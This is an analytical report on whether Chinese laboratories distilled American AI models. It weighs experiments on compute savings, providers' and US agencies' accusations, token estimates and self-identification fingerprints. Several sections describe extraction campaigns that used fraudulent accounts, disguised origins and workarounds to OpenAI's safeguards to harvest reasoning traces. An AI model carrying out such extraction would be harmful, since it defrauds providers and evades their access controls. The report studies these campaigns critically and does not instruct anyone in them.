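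Distillation therefore saves compute for the student's developer because someone else has paid for the teacher. A laboratory that uses a foreign company's model is in the most favourable case that Busbridge and colleagues consider, since the teacher is trained and run on someone else's chips. But the law cannot be used to calculate how much such a laboratory saves. It applies to students trained on the teacher's probability for every token, which a text-only interface does not provide, and it predicts loss rather than benchmark scores.

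### Strong models that teach badly

Experiments with written answers have found something similar to the capacity gap. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project on data for reasoning models, compared R1 as a teacher with QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. R1 itself scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance examination. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points in coding and 2.6 in mathematics.

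*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) repeated the comparison with agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. The researchers gave each teacher the same tasks and kept 8,100 successful attempts from each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but produced the worst students, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fewest and produced the best, for students of two sizes. Practice in recovering from mistakes does not seem to explain the result. DeepSeek's longest successful attempts contained more errors than its shortest ones but produced weaker students, and DeepSeek remained the best teacher when the researchers removed every attempt with an explicit error message.

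In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) also found that the model with the best benchmark scores is not necessarily the best teacher. Their default teacher was GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model. The choice of tasks mattered more than many refinements of the data. Among 95 task sources, the best and worst differed by about 30 points on a software repair test.

A likely reason is that a student learns most from text close to what it might have written itself. *From Weeks to Hours* (November 2026) supports this. In that paper, the best teacher is the one whose opening tokens the student's base model already predicts best, so a developer can choose a teacher without generating complete answers from all the candidates.

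These results weaken the assumption that a surprisingly good student model must have learned from the best American model. They also complicate compute accounting, because if a Chinese laboratory learns from GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher's training compute is already included in China's total but not in the laboratory's own.

### Epoch AI's several-fold estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the leading models' broad capabilities with several times less compute. The saving is probably less than tenfold overall, but can be much larger on narrow skills. The estimate draws on the R1 students, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models.

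For the R1 students, Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several times over, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. The MATH figure is a poor guide because scores bunch near the maximum, where a small difference in score can correspond to a very large difference in compute. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter students, for example, are only 1.5 points apart. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students also started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Epoch AI also says that the students learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's report describes fine-tuning on written samples. This correction makes the experiment more relevant to a laboratory that can see only a foreign model's text.

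The model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone allows a fairer estimate, since it shares a base model with the distilled student and also reasons at length. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, as in Epoch AI's trend, the distilled student's lead of 7.1 points is worth

10^(7.1/12) ≈ 3.9

or about four times the compute. That agrees with "several-fold", but the lead amounts to 14 questions out of 198, and the trend itself is loose.

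Olmo 3 is weaker evidence than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI writes that the model outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only that it narrows the gap to those models. The flagship Olmo model beats Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on the 2025 AIME, 78.1 to 70.9, but trails it on the coding test LiveCodeBench, 83.3 to 90.2, and on GPQA, 57.5 to 67.3. On the same trend, a sixfold cut in compute should lower a model's GPQA score by about 9.3 points. Olmo trails by 9.8, so its GPQA score shows no sign of any saving. Where Olmo does well, its developers' careful data selection and reinforcement learning are partly responsible, which is why Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound.

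The evidence from OpenAI's mini models is the least direct. Epoch AI infers from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study also saw little difference between ChatGPT and far less capable student models, so votes are a poor measure of capability here. A model with fewer parameters takes less compute to run, but its training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. OpenAI can also use its own models' weights and output probabilities for distillation, which a foreign laboratory cannot.

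A several-fold saving in training compute is a reasonable guess on this evidence, and a fourfold saving would explain a good part of the tenfold gap estimated for R1. Applying this guess to the leading Chinese models of 2026 is a long extrapolation, because the experiments use students of at most 70 billion parameters, mostly with much stronger teachers. A laboratory close to the frontier has less to learn from a model only slightly ahead of its own.

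### What the student still lacks

The gains shrink quickly in small students. The R1 student with 1.5 billion parameters scores 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but on GPQA Diamond it scores 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%, and guessing would score 25%. Reasoning traces helped it with school mathematics far more than with questions that also require scientific knowledge. Similarly, Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

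Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on a chosen set of benchmarks and less well elsewhere. Raoof and colleagues tested for this by setting aside five benchmarks until they had finished designing their data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples, and its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Scores rose sharply on several of the benchmarks they had set aside, including from 6.8% to 47.8% on one about medical records. The score on a test of code editing rose only from 28.9% to 32.4%. The gains therefore spread beyond the benchmarks used in development, although unevenly, and all seven benchmarks tested the use of tools or code.

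Uneven performance across tasks can help an observer explain a surprisingly high benchmark score. A model that does well in competition mathematics but poorly in factual recall looks more like a small distilled model than the product of a large secret pre-training run. This is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning on mathematics can produce the same profile.

Student models also benefit from reinforcement learning after distillation. DeepSeek left it out of its experiment to isolate the effect of the traces, but expected it to raise scores substantially. Raoof and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model did better on average after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone. Olmo 3 also improved at each stage of its training. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks an initial set of a teacher's answers is most useful when a laboratory enters a new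 domain, such as research-level physics, and that much work follows. He also thinks such data contributes a smaller share of final performance as laboratories have expanded reinforcement learning.

Much of the newer distillation happens inside a single laboratory. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, then combined them in one student model by correcting the student's own attempts token by token. The student matched or exceeded the best specialist in most domains. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba says its small models took little compute to train because they were distilled from its own larger ones. A full count of a laboratory's own compute should include the compute used to train such teachers, as well as the specialists behind DeepSeek-V4.

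## What AI companies and governments have reported

Experiments show how much compute distillation could save, but not whether a particular laboratory used it. Most of the public evidence on that question comes from the American companies whose models were allegedly distilled. A company that sells access to a model can see which accounts sent requests, what they asked and what the model answered, but not what the customer did with the answers. To explain a foreign model's abilities by distillation, an investigator would have to show that the requests came from the laboratory, that the laboratory trained on the answers, and that this training made a substantial difference. Almost everything the companies have disclosed concerns where the requests came from.

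### The case against DeepSeek in 2025

Within days of R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had distilled its models without permission. It also opened an investigation with Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people with suspected links to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. That timing is consistent with distillation, since DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1 a month later. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and neither company published volumes, account records or examples of the requests.

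David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not present it. He also credited DeepSeek with getting more out of older chips, so he did not treat distillation as the whole explanation.

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. The committee drew on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee's conclusion adds little independent support to OpenAI's account.

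Later descriptions of these events are firmer than the original statements. In a 2026 brief, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, the Washington research institute FDD writes that both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. In February 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, stated as fact that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

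In a revised version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company had not deliberately added AI-written text. Some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model could have learned from those models indirectly. The presence of AI-written text in ordinary web data is called contamination, and it could also explain why a model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

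These replies contradict part of OpenAI's accusation but leave another part unanswered. A laboratory could use a foreign model to grade answers or filter data without copying the model's reasoning or adding its text to pre-training data.

### The disclosures of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models to train R1's successor. According to the Taipei Times, an internal review had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees who disguised where their requests came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically. A laboratory building a training dataset would be expected to do this, but developers also automate requests when they compare their own model with a rival's. Press accounts of the memo do not include the number of exchanges.

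OpenAI had a commercial interest in the matter because it charges for its best services and has to recover billions of dollars in investment, while most Chinese models have no monthly subscription. Its claims could still be true, but this interest is a reason to want independent evidence for them.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first detailed counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, but the three campaigns were very different in size.

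DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges. Its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade work against set criteria, and suggest inoffensive replies to questions that are politically sensitive in China. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. 150,000 exchanges are too few for Claude to have graded much of a large reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2.5-32B alone produced about 5 million attempts, so 150,000 grades would have covered 3% of them. That many grades would still have been enough to help train a grader that costs less to run than Claude.

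Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million exchanges, mostly on coding, data analysis and the use of tools and computers. Anthropic matched information attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces later in the campaign.

MiniMax generated 13 million exchanges, about four fifths of the total, and concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

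The quick switch suggests that MiniMax wanted the strongest teacher model available, but a company that only used Claude to write software might also have switched quickly. US agencies later said that MiniMax used Claude's coding tool both for distillation and for its own software development, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary engineering work. Anthropic counters that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts were unlike normal use. It describes very large numbers of near-identical prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill, arriving through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

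Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution, based on network addresses, request data and technical infrastructure, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it published only a description of the evidence and one prompt that approximates the real ones. Outsiders can't check the counts or the attributions without the logs. Anthropic would have ordinary reasons to withhold these, since they could contain customers' data and would show the accused laboratories how it had caught them.

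Anthropic also claimed more broadly that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it offered no measurement of this. The claim supports American controls on chip exports, which Anthropic has long favoured, because progress by laboratories with few chips would otherwise suggest that the controls do not work.

In the same month, Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* groups this report with the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of systematic campaigns by Chinese companies. Google's report is weaker support for that than the other two because it did not name a company behind the campaign.

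### The White House memo and the first official replies

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said the government had information indicating this, but he did not publish it. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes a later State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February.

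According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Kratsios wrote that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. He questioned how reliable such models were, and did not think distillation had made the Chinese models equal to American ones. If he is right, part of the Chinese models' unexplained capability is an artefact of benchmarks, and explaining that part requires neither hidden compute nor a large transfer of ability. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues studied in 2023 only appeared to match ChatGPT, but student models in 2025 made real gains.

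China's foreign ministry rejected the memo the next day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the allegations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. He did not address any particular company or campaign. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai gave a more detailed response on 20 May, arguing that American laboratories were treating a widely accepted technique as intellectual property theft and a threat to national security.

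The Chinese and American positions are less opposed than they sound. Anthropic and the US government both accept distillation as a normal and legitimate method, but they object to large-scale use of American models without permission and under false identities. Saying that distillation is common practice does not answer that objection, though it is a fair answer to anyone who treats distillation itself as theft.

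Kratsios also promised to share intelligence with American AI companies. Anthropic was already passing technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This sharing makes it hard to count later accusations as separate evidence, because when a company and an agency name the same laboratory, outsiders can't tell whether each investigated independently or one relied on the other.

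### Alibaba, Moonshot and a counter-accusation

In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. The letter attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. SCSP, an American think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The requests concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. SCSP labels this count and the three from February as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

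Alibaba did not respond to questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic wanted to preserve a monopoly. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, also point out that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used without permission. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position but is irrelevant to whether Alibaba's staff sent the requests.

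Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. CyberScoop dates the accusation to June, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates it to July. The US government then threatened sanctions on Chinese companies.

On 27 July, days after that threat, China's commerce ministry accused American companies in turn. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) quotes the ministry's statement that many American AI companies "have distilled Chinese models" during research and training. This is quite plausible, given how many strong models Chinese companies have released openly. But using an open model under a licence that permits it is different from using a closed one against its owner's terms. Permission matters less for counting compute,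 because an American model that learned from a Chinese one would also get some of its ability from compute that its developer's own total leaves out.

Reuters reported in November that US Commerce Department officials had also raised distillation privately with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

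### The advisory of 8 September and the "core" claim

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most detailed government accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, while disguising their access. For most of the companies, the agencies listed which American models the company had used and which skills it had tried to copy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading.

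The agencies said that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, they did not claim that the government directed the campaigns. This distinction matters for an international agreement, because a state may know that its companies distil foreign models without having planned the distillation as a way around limits on compute.

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. A large number of requests shows that a company put effort into collecting answers, but its models might have been nearly as good without them. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, for example, 58,000 extra reasoning traces added almost nothing to the model's performance.

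The claim that distillation is "core" is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's use of compute, since training V3 took almost 20 times as many GPU-hours as R1's reasoning training. It is easier to believe for particular skills, such as coding agents, where a company that is behind could use answers from American models to catch up quickly.

Some details in the advisory also look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of those models came out after that period: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had also released both R1 and V3 by January 2025, though the agencies may have meant the updated versions it released later that year.

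The list for Moonshot has different problems. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on it. One is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use, so distilling it would not have required a false account. Another, "Nano Banana", is the nickname of a Google image model that is also listed under its official name. These problems are a reason not to rely on the lists to work out which teacher contributed to which student, but they do not show that the main accusation is false.

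The agencies may well have evidence that they have not published. A provider could not normally tell from its logs which of another company's models were trained on its data, yet the advisory links data from Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, for example, and data from GPT-4o to Kimi K2. The agencies may have had access to communications or people inside the companies, or they may have guessed from matching dates. Inside access would justify much more confidence than guesswork, but the agencies do not describe their sources.

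None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's embassy in Washington and its commerce ministry rejected the allegations. The ministry called them groundless and promised countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. The agencies made many specific assertions but provided no way to check them. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complain less accurately that the agencies provided no evidence. They also repeat the ministry's charge that American companies distil Chinese models, but name none that did so.

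The agencies recommended that American providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If providers do this, counts of exchanges will become even less informative, because a laboratory could collect millions of answers that make its model worse.

### Larger counts, and OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

Within days of the advisory, Anthropic published much larger figures. According to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), it had now found nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them in one campaign it attributed to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds Zhipu (another name for Z.AI) and Xiaomi to the laboratories Anthropic had previously accused.

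The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) dates the 151 million exchanges to between May and July, and the June count covers 22 April to 5 June. The total for the whole period is therefore between 151 and 180 million.

The overlap also suggests that such counts may be incomplete. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million more in the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or more than 2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled in pace after Anthropic complained about it, or Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed. If Anthropic had missed traffic, the counts for the other laboratories may also be too low, including the small one for DeepSeek.

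These totals may also overstate the amount of training data collected. ClawBeat's summary of Anthropic's findings mentions laboratories that passed their own customers' requests to Claude. A company might do this to collect training examples or only to give its customers better answers than its own model could, and the exchanges would count towards the total in both cases.

On 30 September OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, it said that it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and that the earliest activity dated from the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation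 down.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected. It did not explain how it made the attribution, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic disclosed more in February, when it described the kinds of evidence it had used.

These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but 16,000 genuine reasoning traces could be more useful to a laboratory than millions of routine coding exchanges, given how much the s1 model improved with only 1,000. OpenAI has not said how many of the prompts succeeded.

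### From exchanges to tokens

Training data is normally measured in tokens, so an observer who wants to compare these campaigns with a training run has to estimate the length of an average exchange. Epoch AI has put MiniMax's 13 million exchanges at up to 100 billion tokens. That implies

100 × 10⁹ ÷ 13 × 10⁶ ≈ 7,700 tokens per exchange

This rate is plausible for long reasoning. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 contained 4.3 billion tokens, or about 5,400 each. The rate may be far too high for coding agents, because an agent works in many short steps and usually resends the whole conversation with each request. Suppose a task takes 50 requests and each step adds 300 tokens. The conversation grows from 300 tokens to 15,000, so the average exchange is about 7,650 tokens long, but the whole task contains only 15,000 tokens of distinct text, or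 300 per exchange.

The table below applies both rates to Anthropic's counts.

| Laboratory | Reported exchanges | Tokens at 300 per exchange | Tokens at 7,700 per exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 45 million | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 1 billion | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 3.9 billion | 100 billion |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 8.6 billion | 220 billion |
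| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 45 billion | 1.2 trillion |

The higher column is better treated as a ceiling than a best guess, because it comes from an "up to" figure for one company. The right rate also differs between laboratories. DeepSeek's requests for written-out reasoning were probably long and its requests for grades short, while MiniMax and Alibaba concentrated on coding and other long tasks, where repeated text is most common. Even if the counts are right, an uncertainty of a factor of 25 is reasonable, and the agencies' phrase "billions of tokens" is too vague to narrow it.

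Even at the upper limit, most of these datasets are small compared with pre-training data. Moonshot's 26 billion tokens are less than 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which it trained Kimi K2. Alibaba's 1.2 trillion would be a larger addition, about 6% of the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5, though its newer models probably trained on more. But the campaigns look large compared with fine-tuning data. Every laboratory except DeepSeek could have collected more than the 4.3 billion tokens that brought the largest Qwen student within ten points of R1.

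The conversion also allows a check on one of Anthropic's arguments about chips. Anthropic says that distillation at this scale itself requires advanced chips, so that export controls limit it too. Training a model with K2's 32 billion active parameters once on 26 billion tokens would take

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (26 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, about 150 H100s could do that in a day, so export controls would hardly restrict this step. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for the rest of the process, because the laboratory needs a good base model, and reinforcement learning on tasks that Claude had written would take many more chips than training the model to copy its answers.

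### What Chinese developers have written themselves

Evidence from Chinese developers comes closest to showing actual training on American models' outputs. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In several of the papers, researchers describe which American model they used, what they asked it for and which Chinese model they trained on the results.

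In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the strongest models. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a paper by Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using plans generated by GPT-4o to train a small model that coordinates AI agents. None of the three organisations responded to Reuters.

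These papers settle the question that the providers' logs leave open, but only for the models they describe, which are research projects and small or specialised models whose researchers openly published what they had done. They do not show that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's reasoning, or that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5. They do make it harder to argue that Chinese developers have no interest in the practice or no experience of it. Reuters also found that specialist workers now prepare such material and that companies have built software to automate the process.

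In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation along with other kinds of training. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models in particular. Factories have good reason to want small, cheap models, and a company can distil those from a large Chinese model as well as from an American one.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts developers who are short of compute because they need to ask an American model an expensive question only once and can then reuse the answer in training. This explains a motive and is consistent with the costs of fine-tuning, but it does not show how much distillation adds to a leading model.

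A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures by Anthropic and the agencies do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector either. Measuring it directly would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, much as DeepSeek did with Qwen2.5-32B. Only the laboratories have the data to do that for their leading models.

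## Signs in a model's answers: self-identification and style

Providers' account logs and laboratories' training records are private, but anyone with access to a model can ask it questions. If a student model learned from a particular teacher, its answers may contain a fingerprint, a feature that points back to that teacher. The best-known example is a model that identifies itself as another company's model.

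### Models that give another model's name

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, and users soon noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Neowin reported that when a user asked "What model are you?", V3 answered "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture." The AI researcher Lucas Beyer got a similar answer in five of eight attempts.

A language model can misidentify itself because it has no way to look up who built it. Danshyna (2024) explains in *A new Chinese AI model calls itself ChatGPT. Here’s why it’s happening* that such models learn patterns from billions of examples to predict text. If "I'm ChatGPT" often follows "Who are you?" in the training text, the model will give that answer a high probability. Developers usually correct this by adding examples with the right name during fine-tuning, but the model can still give the old answer when the question is phrased unusually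 or asked in another language.

*Some models don't identify with their official name* describes an early 2026 survey that tested 102 models with 32 short prompts in English and Chinese. The survey used no system prompt, the hidden instructions that often tell a model what to call itself. More than a third of the models gave another model's name at least once. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, called itself ChatGPT in most fresh conversations.

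| Model | Wrong name | How often | Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | ChatGPT | 5 of 8 answers | Direct question |
| DeepSeek-V3, early 2026 | Mainly ChatGPT | 16% | 32 short prompts, including greetings |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, early 2026 | Mainly ChatGPT | 77% | Same 32 prompts |
| Kimi K2.5, early 2026 | Mainly Claude | 39% | Same 32 prompts |
| Kimi K3, 17 July 2026 | Claude | 4 of 10 answers | "Who are you?" |
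| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, November 2026 | ChatGPT | 64% | Identity questions |

The two rates for DeepSeek-V3 show that the error rate depends heavily on the prompts and on who hosts the model. In a larger survey of 190 models in eight languages, about 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. It also matters whether a model always gives the same wrong name. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 got their name wrong, they called themselves Claude at least 95% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong even more often, in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names. It seems never to have learned a name, but Kimi's consistent use of "Claude" needs another explanation.

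### Contamination as the rival explanation

The main innocent explanation is contamination from web text, which DeepSeek gave as the reason V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. ChatGPT has been on the web much longer than DeepSeek, and the pre-training data for Olmo 3, an open American model, mentions it nearly a thousand times as often (62.8 million mentions to 65,831).

American models also misidentify themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. Anyone who treats Kimi's answers as proof that Moonshot distilled Claude should also treat Claude's as proof that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. A simpler explanation for Claude's mistake is that its training data included Chinese web pages about AI assistants.

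The case against Kimi K3 is somewhat stronger. In one test, K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, while a Qwen model never did. If both companies trained on much the same web pages, contamination alone should have affected both models, although Alibaba may have trained Qwen harder to give its own name. When researchers wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let it continue, it also produced dated labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude, but it produced no such labels for other companies' models.

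It is unclear how K3 learned these labels. Claude models don't use them to describe themselves, so K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's answers alone. They could have come from records of requests to Anthropic's API, which would suggest deliberate collection. But programmers also put these labels in public code, so K3 could have learned them from the web.

### A thousand ordinary answers

A 2026 experiment tested whether a student model can adopt its teacher's name when that name is absent from the training data. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday requests from six teachers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They removed examples that mentioned AI models or laboratories, then fine-tuned open models on each teacher's answers and, as a control, on human-written answers. They asked each student 22 questions about its identity,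 eight times each.

Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model identified as a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised this to 70.5%, but training on the human answers also raised it, to 45.5%. Training on Claude's answers had a much clearer effect. Olmo called itself Claude in 2.8% of answers after training on human text, 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 54.0% after training on Claude Sonnet 5's. The other three teachers had little effect.

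The researchers' explanation is that base models have already seen text in Claude's style alongside Claude's name. A student that learns to write like Claude then infers that it is Claude. Three results support this:

- The effect was larger in base models with more recent training data, which contains more AI-written text.
- Students usually named an older, better-known model from the teacher's family instead of the teacher itself.
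- When the researchers rewrote Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models they tested. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its 66 percentage points.

These rates give a rough idea of how much an identity claim should change an observer's mind. For Olmo 3, the relevant ratios are

P(says Claude | trained on Claude Sonnet 4) ÷ P(says Claude | trained on human text) = 52.8 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 19

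P(says GPT | trained on GPT-4o) ÷ P(says GPT | trained on human text) = 70.5 ÷ 45.5 ≈ 1.5

On these figures, a claim to be ChatGPT is very weak evidence of distillation, and a claim to be Claude is considerably stronger evidence. But the ratio of 19 comes from one training run on one base model, and it would be lower for a model whose web data contained more of Claude's writing. Asking the same model again adds little evidence, because contamination would affect every answer.

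The experiment suggests that deleting the teacher's name from the training data may not be enough to hide distillation, which answers a common objection to using self-identification as evidence. The absence of a sign is also weak evidence against distillation, since training on GPT-5.5 left hardly any trace. Released models are even harder to interpret, because their developers have usually trained them to give the right name. When the researchers repeated the experiment on ten models with such training, the results varied widely.

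### Classifying a model's style

Models also differ in how they write. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The difference was largely in word choice and remained when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text.

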